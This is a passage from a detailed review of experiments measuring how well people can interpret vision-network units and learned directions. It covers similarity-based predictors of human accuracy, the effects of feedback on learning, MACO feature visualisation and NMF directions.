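But people could also fail at the 99th percentile because the feature is small, blurred or half hidden, so that even a participant who has understood the unit can't find it. A distant taxi, for example, shows very little yellow and black. At the 85th percentile, the two query images may differ so little in activation that unrelated details determine which one ranks higher. Adding references from the same part of the ranking as the query images could separate the two explanations. If accuracy recovered, people must have misjudged how broad the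 feature is from the extreme references; otherwise, the feature was probably too hard to see.

Zimmermann and colleagues also consider whether the harder trials are unfair. If a unit's activations had separate peaks, one for dogs at the very top and another for cars lower down, references from the top would show only dogs, and nobody could learn about the cars from them. They plotted the activations of 15 random units and found a single peak that tapers off smoothly. This is only partly reassuring, because the 15 units came from InceptionV1, which was not one of the two networks in the harder test. A smooth distribution also doesn't rule out a gradual change in what the photographs show as activations fall. The activations of the cat, fox and car unit in *Feature Visualization* could taper off smoothly even if most of the cats rank above most of the cars.

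The harder trials also changed which units looked easy. People did worse on almost every unit, but how much worse had little to do with how well they had done on that unit before. Among the units that nearly everyone got right with extreme query images, some became very hard and others stayed relatively easy. (By an oversight, only 63 of the 80 units in this comparison were the same at every level of difficulty. The overall decline looks the same when the researchers include only those 63.) The researchers call the share of right answers a unit's "interpretability score", but it depends heavily on which query images people see.

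### Two failed predictions about easy units

Zimmermann and colleagues had 30 answers for each of 767 units, enough to look for properties that make a unit easy to interpret. They tested two plausible ones.

They expected units with localised activation, where the high values in the response grid cluster in one spot, to be easier. A person might find a feature more quickly in one place than spread over the whole image. The researchers measured the local contrast in each unit's grids and compared it with people's accuracy. The rank correlations were weak, between −0.24 and 0.14 depending on the network.

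They also expected units with sparse activation to be easier to interpret. A unit that doesn't respond to most images probably responds to something specific, such as a particular pattern, which people might recognise more easily than something vague. The researchers measured sparseness both as the share of grid positions without a positive response and as the share of images with no positive response at any position. Neither measure was meaningfully related to accuracy.

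A layer's depth was not a much better predictor. The relationship was strong only in the two CLIP networks, where later layers had easier units.

These properties all describe the unit, but participants see only 18 reference images and two query images. A unit may respond at one sharply defined spot in every photograph, but if the nine photographs share many other features, participants can't tell which one matters. Conversely, a unit with a diffuse response can be easy for participants if its strongest images are all green and its weakest are all red. The predictor that did work is calculated only from the images participants see.

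### A rule that only compares pictures

This predictor is a program that takes the participant's place and picks the query image that looks more like the strongly activating references and less like the minimally activating ones. Klindt, Zimmermann and Brendel (2024) presented it at a workshop in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. The full version, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, followed later that year.

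The program uses DreamSim to measure how alike two images look. DreamSim runs each image through several vision networks to turn it into a list of numbers, then calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists (1 if they point in the same direction, lower the more their directions differ). It had been adjusted to agree with people's judgements about which images look alike.

Let $f(q,e)$ be the similarity between a query image $q$ and a reference image $e$. The program averages this over all $K$ images in a set of references $E$, with $K=9$:

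$$s(q,E)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{e\in E}f(q,e)$$

It then subtracts the query image's similarity to the minimally activating references $E^-$ from its similarity to the strongly activating ones $E^+$:

$$\Delta(q)=s(q,E^+)-s(q,E^-)$$

The query image with the higher $\Delta$ is the program's choice. Since people are not perfectly consistent, the researchers convert the difference into a probability of choosing correctly. If $q^+$ is the right answer and $q^-$ the wrong one,

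$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=\frac{\Delta(q^+)-\Delta(q^-)}{0.16}$$

A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials with different images. The constant 0.16 is the only part of the rule that the researchers fitted to human answers, using 5% of the units, so that the scores would cover about the same range as people's accuracy. (They print it as a factor that multiplies the difference. With cosine similarities, $p$ could then never exceed about 0.65, yet they report average scores of 0.99, so it probably divides, as it does here.)

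The following similarities are invented. They use the wasp references and two of the pairs from the first section.

| Query image | Average similarity to the wasps, hornets and bees | Average similarity to the snowfield, grey sea and white plate | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hornet (right answer) | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Foggy harbour | 0.22 | 0.48 | −0.26 |
| Zebra (right answer) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
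| Lemon | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

For the hornet and the harbour, $z=(0.42+0.26)/0.16=4.25$, which gives $p=0.99$. For the zebra and the lemon, $z=(0.05-0.12)/0.16=-0.44$ and $p=0.39$, so the program favours the lemon. It compares the query image with each reference separately and does not identify what the references have in common, so it cannot detect that the nine insects are relevant because of their stripes.

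The rule also includes the exclusion strategy that some laboratory participants described and gives it as much weight as matching. If pictures that resemble the hornet and the harbour equally replaced the strongly activating references, the first column would cancel out, leaving $z=(0.48-0.20)/0.16=1.75$ and $p=0.85$. The program would still be right 85% of the time because the harbour looks like the snowfield. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* describes a control of this kind for human participants.

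### How closely the rule tracks people

Zimmermann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.80 between the scores and human accuracy across the units in the 2023 dataset. Each unit's human accuracy comes from only about 30 answers and is partly luck, so no predictor could match it perfectly. The researchers simulated such answers and estimated that the highest correlation any predictor could achieve was 0.82, which puts the rule very close to the limit.

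The quality of the similarity measure matters a lot. The researchers also tried two older measures, which rely on older and smaller networks:

| Similarity measure | Correlation with human accuracy across units |
|---|---|
| LPIPS | about 0.5 |
| DISTS | 0.70 |
| DreamSim | 0.80 |

DreamSim also agrees best with people on general tests of which images look alike. So the better a measure captures what people see as similar, the better it predicts which units they find easy. We would expect this if participants match by similarity, but DreamSim also uses more capable networks than the other two measures, which could improve its predictions for other reasons.

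When the researchers compared averages for whole networks instead of single units, the correlation rose to 0.98. That figure is less impressive than it looks because it covers 14 conditions, which include the harder versions of the task as well as the nine networks. People's accuracy was about 80% for every network in the easy version, so much of the spread probably comes from the difficulty of the query images. The rule does predict that effect. Less extreme query images look less like the references, so the program loses accuracy for the same reason that a person matching pictures would.

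The same rule, with no further adjustment, also works for synthetic references. Across conditions, its scores correlated at 0.95 with human accuracy.

To test the rule on new data, the researchers used it to score all the units of InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 that people had not yet judged. From each network, they took the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and tested them with 236 new participants on Mechanical Turk. The predicted accuracy was 99% for the easiest units of both networks. For the hardest units, it was 63% in InceptionV1 and 59% in ResNet-50.

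People did best on the units with high scores and worst on those with low scores, with the randomly chosen units from 2023 in between. The differences between the groups were significant, and accuracy was close to the predicted values. Across the new units, scores and accuracy correlated at 0.85. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.80, because a sample of only very easy and very hard units will produce a high correlation even if the rule can't rank the units within each group.

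The researchers describe this experiment as causal, but they selected units by their scores and did not change how similar the images looked. Units with high scores may also have clearer features, simpler colours or more typical objects, any of which could explain why people did well. The experiment does show that someone can use the scores to predict which units people will find easy, without asking anyone or knowing what the units respond to.

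### What the rule finds in 835 networks

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units with people would cost about $25,000, or a few dollars per unit. They used the similarity rule to score more than 70 million units from 835 networks in about 1,000 hours of computing time, and estimated that the same study with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars.

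The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and InceptionV1 scored highest. Networks that classify ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to have lower scores (a correlation of about −0.5). The human data from 2023 had shown no such relationship for photographs, but nine networks are too few to reveal a moderate trend. Deeper layers and layers with more units tended to score higher. Some networks had a distinct group of units with scores just above 0.5, so the references would apparently be almost useless for them.

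The researchers scored the units of a ResNet-50 after every pass through its training data. The units scored above 0.5 even before training, when all the weights were random. These untrained units depended strongly on colour. A random filter weights red, green and blue differently, so its strongest images may be mostly one colour and its weakest images another, and anyone can match those by colour. A unit can therefore score high without having learned anything.

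The average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then declined while the network's classifications kept improving. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes and later replaces them with more complex ones. What the trained units respond to would then be harder to guess because they detect features that are more useful for classification.

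The rule can also score learned directions. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Supporters of this method hope that each direction will represent one clear feature. In a layer of InceptionV1 whose units already scored 0.91, the directions scored between 0.90 and 0.92, so there was hardly any benefit. In a layer of ResNet-50 that started at 0.85, the best autoencoder reached 0.92. The directions may well be clearer in ways that this score doesn't measure, since it measures only how well a direction's extreme images match each other and differ from those at the other end.

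### Whether people match by overall similarity

The rule's success suggests, but does not prove, that participants do what the program does. The task gives them reasons to, since they are asked which images fit together, and the time and pay encourage quick decisions. The laboratory participants also named colours, patterns and small objects as their cues, all of which contribute to how similar two photographs look.

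But a correlation across units can't establish this, because the same units may be easy for people and the program for different reasons. For example, if a unit responds to snow-covered mountains, its nine references look very similar, so the program scores highly. A participant who carefully works out what the unit responds to will also do well, because consistent images make the feature obvious. If a unit's nine references are unrelated, the program finds no close match and the participant finds no common feature. Both strategies therefore produce the same ranking of units by difficulty.

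Zimmermann and colleagues don't claim to have modelled how people think. They describe two possible strategies. A person could identify a pattern that the strongly activating references share and find it in one of the query images, or identify a pattern that the minimally activating references share and rule out the query image that contains it. Both strategies involve recognising a shared pattern, and the program has no step that does this. It could only approximate this step if DreamSim's lists of numbers already encode features like stripes or fur. They may do so to some extent, because the networks behind DreamSim learned from large numbers of images and the lists describe much more than raw pixels.

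A program with no concept of a unit's feature is predicted to do about as well as people on both easy and hard units. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a person has understood a unit, whatever strategy they used. The researchers warn that if developers train networks to score well on this measure, the networks may pass the test while their inner workings remain obscure.

Trials would be more informative if overall similarity and the feature favoured different images, as in the example with the zebra and the lemon. The matched query images in *Feature Accentuation* also keep people from relying on overall similarity. Researchers could also search the existing data for trials where the program picks the wrong image by a wide margin. If people also got those trials wrong, they probably matched the images in much the same way, but if they were mostly right, they must have noticed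 something that DreamSim misses.

### What the released data can and cannot answer

Such a comparison should be possible with the researchers' published data. According to its description, the dataset *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) contains each participant's choice, confidence rating and reaction time, along with the query and reference images. Anyone could run the similarity rule on the same trials and measure how well it agrees with people on individual choices, for example with the kappa statistic from the covering experiment. The 2024 paper reports agreement only for averages over a unit or a whole condition.

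The data may not show how people's strategies changed during a session. The file description doesn't mention the order of the trials, which is needed to tell whether a participant's last ten answers were better than the first ten. But this description belongs to the first version of the dataset, which has somewhat fewer responses than the paper reports (over 120,000 instead of 130,000), so a later version may include more information.

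The researchers excluded anyone who took part a second time, because practice could have biased the results, and 10,570 responses failed the quality checks for that reason alone. But they don't report whether accuracy rose over each participant's 40 main trials, even though everyone received feedback after every trial. Since no participant saw the same unit twice, any improvement would have to come from a better general approach.

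## What feedback teaches people about a model's features

The lay participants in the laboratory said that feedback taught them new strategies. In the unit-guessing experiments, the next trial almost always showed a new unit, so participants who made a mistake could rarely try another idea about the same unit. From one unit to the next, they could carry over only general lessons, such as how the task works and which kinds of cue tend to help. Studies in which people learned to predict a whole network or a rule about drawings provide better evidence on learning from feedback.

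### One unit many times, or many units once

Suppose Ada and Ben both start with the invented wasp unit from the first section. They see the lemon and the zebra, guess the feature is "yellow", and learn that the zebra was the right answer. Ada then gets more trials with the same unit, while Ben gets a new unit each time.

| Trial | Ada (same unit) | Ben (new units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guesses "yellow" and picks the lemon. Wrong: it was the zebra | Guesses "yellow" and picks the lemon. Wrong: it was the zebra |
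| 2 | Guesses "insect" and picks a black beetle. Wrong: it was the zebra | Sees green leaves, limes and frogs as references. No longer trusts colour, so picks a brown leaf. Wrong: it was a green bottle |
| 3 | Guesses "stripes" and picks a striped shirt over a canary. Right | Sees coins, plates and clocks as references. Guesses "round" and picks a wheel over a ladder. Right |

Ada and Ben have each got one answer right out of three, with the same amount of feedback. Ada has ruled out two wrong ideas about the unit and found one that works. Ben learned from his first mistake that colour can mislead, so he ignored colour when it mattered. Over dozens of trials, he could still pick up useful habits, such as checking the minimally activating images, and his accuracy might rise without his learning more about the wasp unit.

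Even Ada learns slowly, because from feedback she learns only which of two images was right. No pair of query images is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the features she is considering, so singling out one of 50 can take six trials ($2^6=64$), even if every pair splits the remaining candidates evenly. A pair like the hornet and the foggy harbour rules out almost none of them.

### When the unit-guessing studies gave feedback

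| Experiment | Feedback | Main trials per person | Query images | Right with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, Experiment I | After every trial | 135 | Two different photographs | 92% |
| Borowski and colleagues, Experiment II | After every trial | 160 | Two different photographs | 91% (largest display) |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covering experiment | Practice only | 18 | Two copies of one photograph | 67% |
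| Zimmermann and colleagues, nine networks | After every trial | 40 | Two different photographs | About 80% |

The covering experiment was the only one without feedback on the main trials, and it had the lowest score. This is weak evidence about the effect of feedback because the experiment also used a harder task and had no minimally activating images, and either difference could explain the lower score. Scores also differed by about 12 points between Experiment I and the nine-network study, although both gave people feedback after every trial.

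In Experiment I, people scored close to chance without reference images, even though they found out the right answer after each of those 45 trials. So feedback didn't teach them a general rule for recognising the right photograph without references, perhaps because no such rule exists for these units.

Even the practice feedback in the covering experiment may have taught people less than it seems. Zimmermann and colleagues drew each practice block from a pool of only ten trials, so someone who failed the first block would see an average of one or two of the same trials in the second and could pass partly from memory. The group without reference images didn't have to pass a block, because there was no obvious right answer without them. That group probably got less feedback, which may explain a small part of the seven-point gap between people with and without references.

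None of these experiments randomly assigned people to work with or without feedback, and no other unit-guessing study seems to have done so. That experiment would be easy to run online, since half of the participants could do the same trials without seeing the right answers. But to find out whether feedback teaches people about a unit, the researchers would also have to show each unit several times.

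### Fifty answers from one network

The closest available comparison is about a whole network rather than individual units. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to predict the behaviour of a network that answers questions about photographs. The network chooses from 1,000 possible answers and was right about 62% of the time on a standard test, compared with 83% for people.

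Each participant saw one question, such as "What time is it?", with 100 different photographs. Some predicted whether the network would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. During the first 50 trials, one group found out after each prediction whether the network had been right, or what it had answered. They also saw a running score and could scroll back through earlier feedback. The other group got no feedback. The last 50 trials tested everyone without feedback.

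| Task | Simple fixed guess | Without feedback | After 50 trials with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the network be right? | 58.3% (always "yes") | 62.7% | 75.8% |
| What exactly will it answer? | 31.4% (its most common answer to that question) | 21.3% | 51.1% |

In the exact-answer task, someone who found out that the network nearly always answers "no" to "Is it raining?" could do quite well on that question without looking at the photographs. Knowing the network's most common answer to each question would raise accuracy from 21% to 31%, about a third of the total gain. The other 20 points require knowing something more, such as which photographs lead to which answers. For instance, people learned that the network answers the time question with words like "daytime" instead of clock times, and that its counts depend on the rough layout of the scene.

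It's harder to tell what people learned about the network's mistakes. In a separate test without feedback, 88 people expected it to succeed on 75% of the question-and-photograph pairs, but it was right on only about 62%. They were especially optimistic about counting, which such networks do badly. Feedback can correct this optimism without teaching people anything about features. If a participant saw the same question with every photograph, and the network usually gets that question wrong, they could do well by always predicting failure. Chandrasekaran and colleagues don't report how accurate that strategy would be for each question.

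The gain was much larger for exact answers (30 points) than for mistakes (13 points). The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of guessing one of 1,000 answers without experience of the network. The feedback was also more informative, since it revealed the answer itself, not just whether it was correct. Feedback in the unit-guessing task is more like the right-or-wrong kind.

These gains are large, but the study was very small. The researchers describe two people for each combination of question, task and feedback condition, which would be 56 people, but they report a total of 28. Each percentage in the last two columns is therefore based on 14 people, or possibly only seven. The researchers also don't say whether they assigned people to the conditions at random. Only the feedback group saw a running score, so some of the difference could be due to motivation.

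### Better in training, worse on the test

Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained 14 more people with groups of photographs instead of single ones. Each training trial showed four to 16 photographs to which the network had given the same answer. Participants guessed that answer and then got feedback. The test still used single photographs.

| Training | Right during training | Right on the test |
|---|---|---|
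| One photograph at a time | 49.3% | 51.1% |
| Groups with the same answer | 68.7% | 41.6% |

The groups of photographs made the training easier, but people learned less from it. The researchers suggest that looking for what a group had in common kept people from noticing how individual photographs related to the network's answers.

This result may also apply to units, because nine strongly activating references are a similar kind of group. If it does, people could be good at spotting what the references share and still have trouble judging one new photograph. But each group here corresponded to an answer from the whole network, and people had to remember what they had learned, whereas participants guessing what a unit responds to can see the references while they choose.

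### When explanations add nothing to the answers

In other conditions, participants saw one of three explanations along with the photograph and question:

- A bar chart of the network's confidence in its five most likely answers, without the answers themselves.
- Maps of which parts of the photograph and which words of the question the network weighted most.
- A heatmap made with Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to estimate which regions of an image influenced an answer.

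People who had both feedback and an explanation did no better than people who had only feedback. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, added two more conditions to the same experiment. Some people saw explanations and feedback only during training, and others saw explanations during the test but never got feedback. Neither group did significantly better than the matching group without explanations.

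It isn't very surprising that explanations didn't help people who got no feedback. A heatmap may show that the network relied on the sky, but a person who has never seen the network's answers doesn't know what it answers when it relies on the sky. Feedback could show them, yet explanations didn't help people who got feedback either. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

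Some of the explanations also contained little useful information. In the 2018 study, a small neural network trained to predict mistakes from the five highest confidence values was right only 61% of the time, while people with no feedback and no explanation were right 63% of the time. The heatmaps were more informative. A program that predicted mistakes from the question and the photograph was right 65% of the time, and one that used the heatmap instead of the photograph reached 73%. But these programs learned from tens of thousands of examples, whereas people had 50.

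### Three short training sessions

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) also tested whether explanations help people learn to predict a network. In each of three rounds, their 1,150 online participants studied five images together with the network's answers, without guessing them first, then predicted its answers for seven new images. The five examples from that round stayed available during the test, so people didn't need to memorise them. Some participants also saw a heatmap with each training image, but nobody saw heatmaps during the tests.

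Each of the three tasks had two possible answers. In the first, a network told huskies from wolves by the background (snow or grass) instead of the animal. In the second, a network sorted leaves into two plant families that people can't easily tell apart by shape. In the third, the images showed red foxes and kit foxes, which the network often confused. For the husky and fox tasks, the researchers made sure the network was wrong on half of the images, so anyone who simply named the correct animal would score 50%.

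The table compares people who saw only the answers with people who also saw one kind of heatmap (the study tested six).

| Task | Training | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | Answers only | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% |
| Husky or wolf | Answers and Grad-CAM | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% |
| Leaf families | Answers only | 70.1% | 76.8% | 78.6% |
| Leaf families | Answers and SmoothGrad | 83.0% | 85.7% | 86.3% |
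| Red fox or kit fox | Answers only | 58.8% | 62.2% | 58.8% |
| Red fox or kit fox | Answers and SmoothGrad | 50.3% | 55.0% | 61.4% |

Each percentage comes from about 30 people and 210 answers, so it could easily be off by five to seven points. Small changes between sessions therefore don't mean much.

For huskies and wolves, the heatmap made a large difference after only five examples. After ten more, people who saw only the answers were still about 21 points behind. This makes sense, because people naturally look at the animal, and the heatmap drew their attention to the background. With the leaves, people who saw only the answers narrowed the gap from 13 to 8 points.

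To compare heatmaps across tasks, Colin and colleagues calculate a utility score:

$$\text{utility}=\frac{\text{accuracy after training with the explanation}}{\text{accuracy after training without it}}$$

Averaged over the sessions, people who had trained with Grad-CAM on the huskies and wolves made 34% more correct predictions than people who had trained without it, a score of 1.34. A heatmap unrelated to the network scored 0.95 on the same task, so the benefit didn't come merely from having something extra to look at.

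For the foxes, none of the six kinds of heatmap led to a significant improvement, and people who saw only the answers did no better after 15 examples than after five. The researchers suspect that the heatmaps show where to look but not what to look for. For example, a person may learn that the ears matter without learning which shape of ear makes the network answer "kit fox".

The sessions show that people can learn something about a network from very few examples, at least when its answers depend on a cue they can see and describe. But everyone saw the network's answers, so we can't tell how much of the improvement between sessions came from seeing them and how much came from practice. The study also doesn't show whether people learn more by guessing and being wrong than by looking at the answers straight away.

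### How people change rules under feedback

Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, tracked which rule a person was using as training went on, which neither of these studies did. They used a much simpler task, in which 207 people sorted drawings of bugs into "good" and "bad" and found out after every trial whether they were right. The bugs differed in their wings, antennae and body pattern, and each feature had two versions, which made eight different bugs. Participants completed 240 trials in five blocks of 48, then took a short test without feedback.

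One feature was enough to sort six of the eight bugs. If the feature was wings, for example, bugs with round wings might be good and bugs with double wings bad. The other two bugs were exceptions that this rule would sort wrongly.

The researchers worked out people's strategies from their choices instead of asking about them. For each block, they compared a person's answers with those of nine fixed strategies, such as following the wing rule, following it but also knowing the exceptions, relying on an irrelevant feature, or always pressing the same key. Suppose a strategy predicts $k$ of a person's $N$ answers. The share it gets wrong, $\varepsilon=1-k/N$, counts as slips, and the strategy's score is

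$$\text{BIC}=-2\big[k\ln(1-\varepsilon)+(N-k)\ln\varepsilon\big]+\ln N$$

Lower scores are better. The last term is a small penalty for estimating $\varepsilon$. Random guessing has no penalty and scores $2N\ln 2$, or 66.5 for a block of 48 trials. A strategy that predicts 42 of the 48 answers scores 40.0, which is clearly better than guessing. One that predicts 31 scores 66.3, which is barely better. A person whom the study counts as following a rule may therefore have broken it in as many as 17 of the 48 trials.

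The order of the trials made a large difference:

| Order of the trials | Knew the rule and exceptions at the test | Followed only the rule at the test |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions on 25% of trials throughout | 44% | 30% |
| No exceptions at first, rising to 50% | 65% | 22% |
| 50% exceptions at first, falling to none | 19% | 57% |

When the share of exceptions stayed at 25%, people usually found the simple rule first. In the first block, they were right on 44% of the exceptions, which is worse than guessing, because the rule gives the wrong answer for these bugs. In the third block, 48% of people followed only the rule and 25% also knew the exceptions. From that block on, people took longer to answer exceptions than other bugs, which suggests that many had begun to treat the exceptions differently.

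Many people kept a rule that feedback had contradicted dozens of times, which is understandable because the rule was right on three-quarters of the trials. Introducing the exceptions gradually helped more people move beyond it. Starting with the exceptions did not, possibly because people forgot them when they stopped appearing. When Rubruck and colleagues trained small neural networks on the same sequences of trials, forgetting explained the harm from early exceptions but not the benefit of late ones.

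What people had learned beforehand also mattered. In a second experiment, 1,027 people first learned to sort a different set of bugs. Some could sort them by a single feature, while others had to combine two. They then did the task with exceptions. When the share of exceptions stayed constant, 42% of the single-feature group knew the exceptions by the last block, compared with 51% of the two-feature group. When the exceptions came in gradually, the single-feature group did better, with 79% compared with 73%.

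Earlier research supports this. Rubruck and colleagues describe experiments in which people who had first learned that colour was irrelevant could then do hundreds of trials without noticing that it now predicted the right answer every time.

Everyone in the bug experiments got feedback during training, so the results show how people learn from feedback but not how much they would have learned without it. They would have learned nothing in this task, since participants could only find out which bugs were "good" from the feedback. In the unit-guessing task, participants have reference images to go by even without feedback.

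### What the bugs may suggest about units

Nobody has yet run such an experiment with units, so applying these results to them is an inference. The bugs are also much simpler than photographs, differing in only three features. When exceptions made up a quarter of the trials, each of the two exceptions appeared 30 times, so people could memorise them. To learn an exception for a unit, people would have to recognise it in photographs they had never seen.

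Even so, something similar could happen if people saw the same unit many times, for example the one in *Feature Visualization* that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. If most of the right answers showed cats and foxes, people would probably settle on a rule like "furry animals" and treat cars as an exception. Based on the evidence from the bugs, they might be more likely to learn about the cars if cars became more common later in training.

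With a new unit on every trial, people can't learn exceptions for a particular unit, but they can learn a rule for the whole task, such as "match the colours". Feedback would confirm this rule whenever it led to the right image, whatever the unit responds to. In the covering experiment, for instance, the saliency shortcut was right on 61% of the trials, so feedback would usually have confirmed it, and someone who followed it might have had little reason to look for a better rule.

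Practice trials could strengthen such habits. In both the covering experiment and the nine-network study, researchers hand-picked easy examples for practice, and the most obvious cue usually works on easy examples. Participants may have started the main trials with a simple rule that had just worked, like the people who had first learned to sort bugs by a single feature. Adding practice trials in which the obvious cue fails could prevent this, but it would also give people a hint about how to choose, which Zimmermann and colleagues were careful to avoid.

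## How people's guesses change with the explanation they are given

The query images, instructions and feedback all affect how well people do, but researchers can also change the explanation itself. Between 2023 and 2026, several teams with some members in common made synthetic images look more natural, replaced single units with learned directions, and had people point to a feature in a new image instead of choosing between two images.

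### Synthetic images with natural frequencies

The standard method of feature visualisation fails on many large modern networks because it produces images covered in fine noise, no matter how many random shifts and rotations the program applies during optimisation. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues present MACO, a method that prevents this noise.

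MACO treats an image as a sum of waves, which are regular patterns of light and dark stripes, some broad and some very fine. Each wave has a magnitude, which sets its contrast, and a phase, which sets where its bright stripes lie. A sharp edge appears where the stripes of many waves line up. Shifting each wave by a random amount makes the objects in a photograph unrecognisable, even though the magnitudes stay the same.

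Fel and colleagues used the older method to compute images for all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer, and found much more energy in the fine waves than in ImageNet photographs. MACO therefore fixes each wave's magnitude $r$ at its average over a large set of photographs and adjusts only the phases $\varphi$:

$$\varphi^{*}=\arg\max_{\varphi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[a_k\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big]$$

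The expression $r\,e^{i\varphi}$ gives the magnitude and phase of every wave, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ sums the waves into an image. The random change $\tau$ crops the image and adds a little noise before each step. The penalty $R(x)$ from the first section is no longer needed, because the program cannot strengthen the fine waves. MACO can also add a mask that makes regions transparent if they had little effect on the activation during the optimisation.

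The researchers tested the images with the covering task, in which people choose between two copies of a photograph with different parts hidden. They recruited 191 people online and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance. Each person did 57 trials, one for each of 19 classes (such as "peacock" and "hot dog") in each of three networks: VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. The units came from the output layer, so each stood for a whole class. One group saw no reference images, and the others saw four synthetic images per unit, made with the older method, MACO, or MACO and the mask.

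The researchers report differences in log-odds. The last column converts these into ratios of the odds of a right answer.

| Comparison | Difference in log-odds | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|
| MACO with mask, against no images | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| MACO without mask, against no images | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| MACO with mask, against the older method | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| MACO without mask, against the older method | 0.66 | 1.9 |

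If people without images got 60% right, for example, these ratios would mean 75% with masked MACO images, 79% with unmasked ones, and about 66% with the older method. The older method's advantage over no images was not statistically significant. The difference between the two MACO groups wasn't significant either, so the mask didn't clearly help or hurt.

Luck alone would produce fewer than the 17 exclusions seen here. Someone who guesses on all 57 trials has about a 3% chance of scoring low enough to be excluded, so we would expect about six exclusions even if all 191 people had guessed. Some of the 17 may have misread the question and picked the copy in which the important part was hidden.

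People found the vision transformer hardest to predict. Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO helps people understand deeper networks while the older method does not, but their analysis is a weak test of whether MACO's benefit depends on the network. They chose a statistical model in which the benefit is the same in all three networks, and it fit the data only slightly better than a model in which the benefit could differ between them.

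The choice of output-layer units is a more serious limitation. A participant who recognises a peacock in the synthetic images can look for the peacock in the photograph, so the test mainly measures whether the images look like their class. A unit inside a network, however, may respond to something that has no name. The study also had no group that saw photographs as references, so it cannot show whether MACO closes the gap that Borowski and colleagues found between synthetic images and photographs.

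### Units with several unrelated preferences

Better pictures are of limited use if a unit responds to several unrelated things. If five of its nine reference images show cats and four show cars, a participant who looks for what all nine have in common will find nothing, or something irrelevant, such as a shiny surface.

Superposition is one explanation for units that respond to several patterns. A network may need to represent more patterns than a layer has units, so it represents each pattern with a combination of units, and each unit helps represent several patterns. For example, cats might activate units 1 and 2, and cars might activate units 1 and 3.

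| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Amount of "cat" pattern | Amount of "car" pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Car | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

Unit 1's activation is 4 for both photographs, so it can't be used to tell them apart. But the cat's activations are 5 times the pattern (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the car's are 5 times the pattern (0.8, 0, 0.6). These two patterns are learned directions, and ranking photographs by how much of one pattern their activations contain separates cats from cars.

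Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested whether people do better with such directions than with single units. They found the directions by non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of activations $A$ as a product of two smaller tables:

$$A\approx ZD^{\top},\qquad Z\ge 0,\quad D\ge 0$$

Each column of $D$ holds the weights of one direction, and $Z$ holds the amount of each direction in each input. Neither $D$ nor $Z$ may contain negative numbers, so the method can only add directions together.

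The researchers began with 80 units of ResNet50, based on those Zimmermann and colleagues used in 2023. For each unit, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most strongly and learned ten directions from the activations of the unit's whole layer. They kept the direction that was strongest in the most photographs. Participants then did the two-choice task with nine reference images on each side. Half judged single units, and the other half judged the matching directions.

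Their paper has two versions with different third experiments. The one in the first version adds MACO images, and the one in the 2026 revision uses VGG16.

| Experiment | Network | Reference images | Right with single units | Right with learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | Photographs | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II | ResNet50 | Photographs, with similar categories on both sides | 76.2% | 85.1% |
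| III (2024) | ResNet50 | As in II, but with four of the nine on each side replaced by MACO images | 74.1% | 80.0% |
| III (2026) | VGG16 | Photographs | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did better with directions every time, by four to nine percentage points. The advantage was larger in deeper layers, where it reached 17 points in Experiment II. Covering the relevant parts of the photographs also lowered the network's class scores more for directions than for units, except in the earliest stage. The directions are therefore easier to recognise and also seem to matter more to the network's decisions.

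The MACO images did not help. Accuracy was significantly lower in the 2024 version of Experiment III than in Experiment II, and with single units from the deepest layers it was only 68.3%, compared with 80.2% in Experiment I. Participants may have found it hard to compare two kinds of picture at once, or the four synthetic images may have been less informative than the four photographs they replaced.

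The size of the advantage depends on how researchers choose the direction. Colin and colleagues also tried choosing the direction that was most often the strongest across 2,900 photographs instead of 300. People then got 81% right, not significantly better than with single units. The researchers chose the 300-photograph rule partly after seeing such results, which makes the modest advantage in Experiment I less convincing. Experiment II also used the 300-photograph rule and found a larger and clearer advantage.

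The experiments measure how easily people see a common pattern in the top images and recognise it in a new one, which Colin and colleagues call visual coherence. If a direction separates cats from cars, its top images will look more alike, so a participant who matches pictures by overall similarity will benefit as much as one who works out the feature.

The choice between units and directions can also affect which network seems easier to understand. With single units, people did about equally well on ResNet50 and VGG16, but with directions, they did better on ResNet50. The researchers found that each direction's weights were spread more widely over the layer's units in ResNet50. This suggests more superposition, which would make its single units a poor guide to how understandable the network is.

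### Answering from the category

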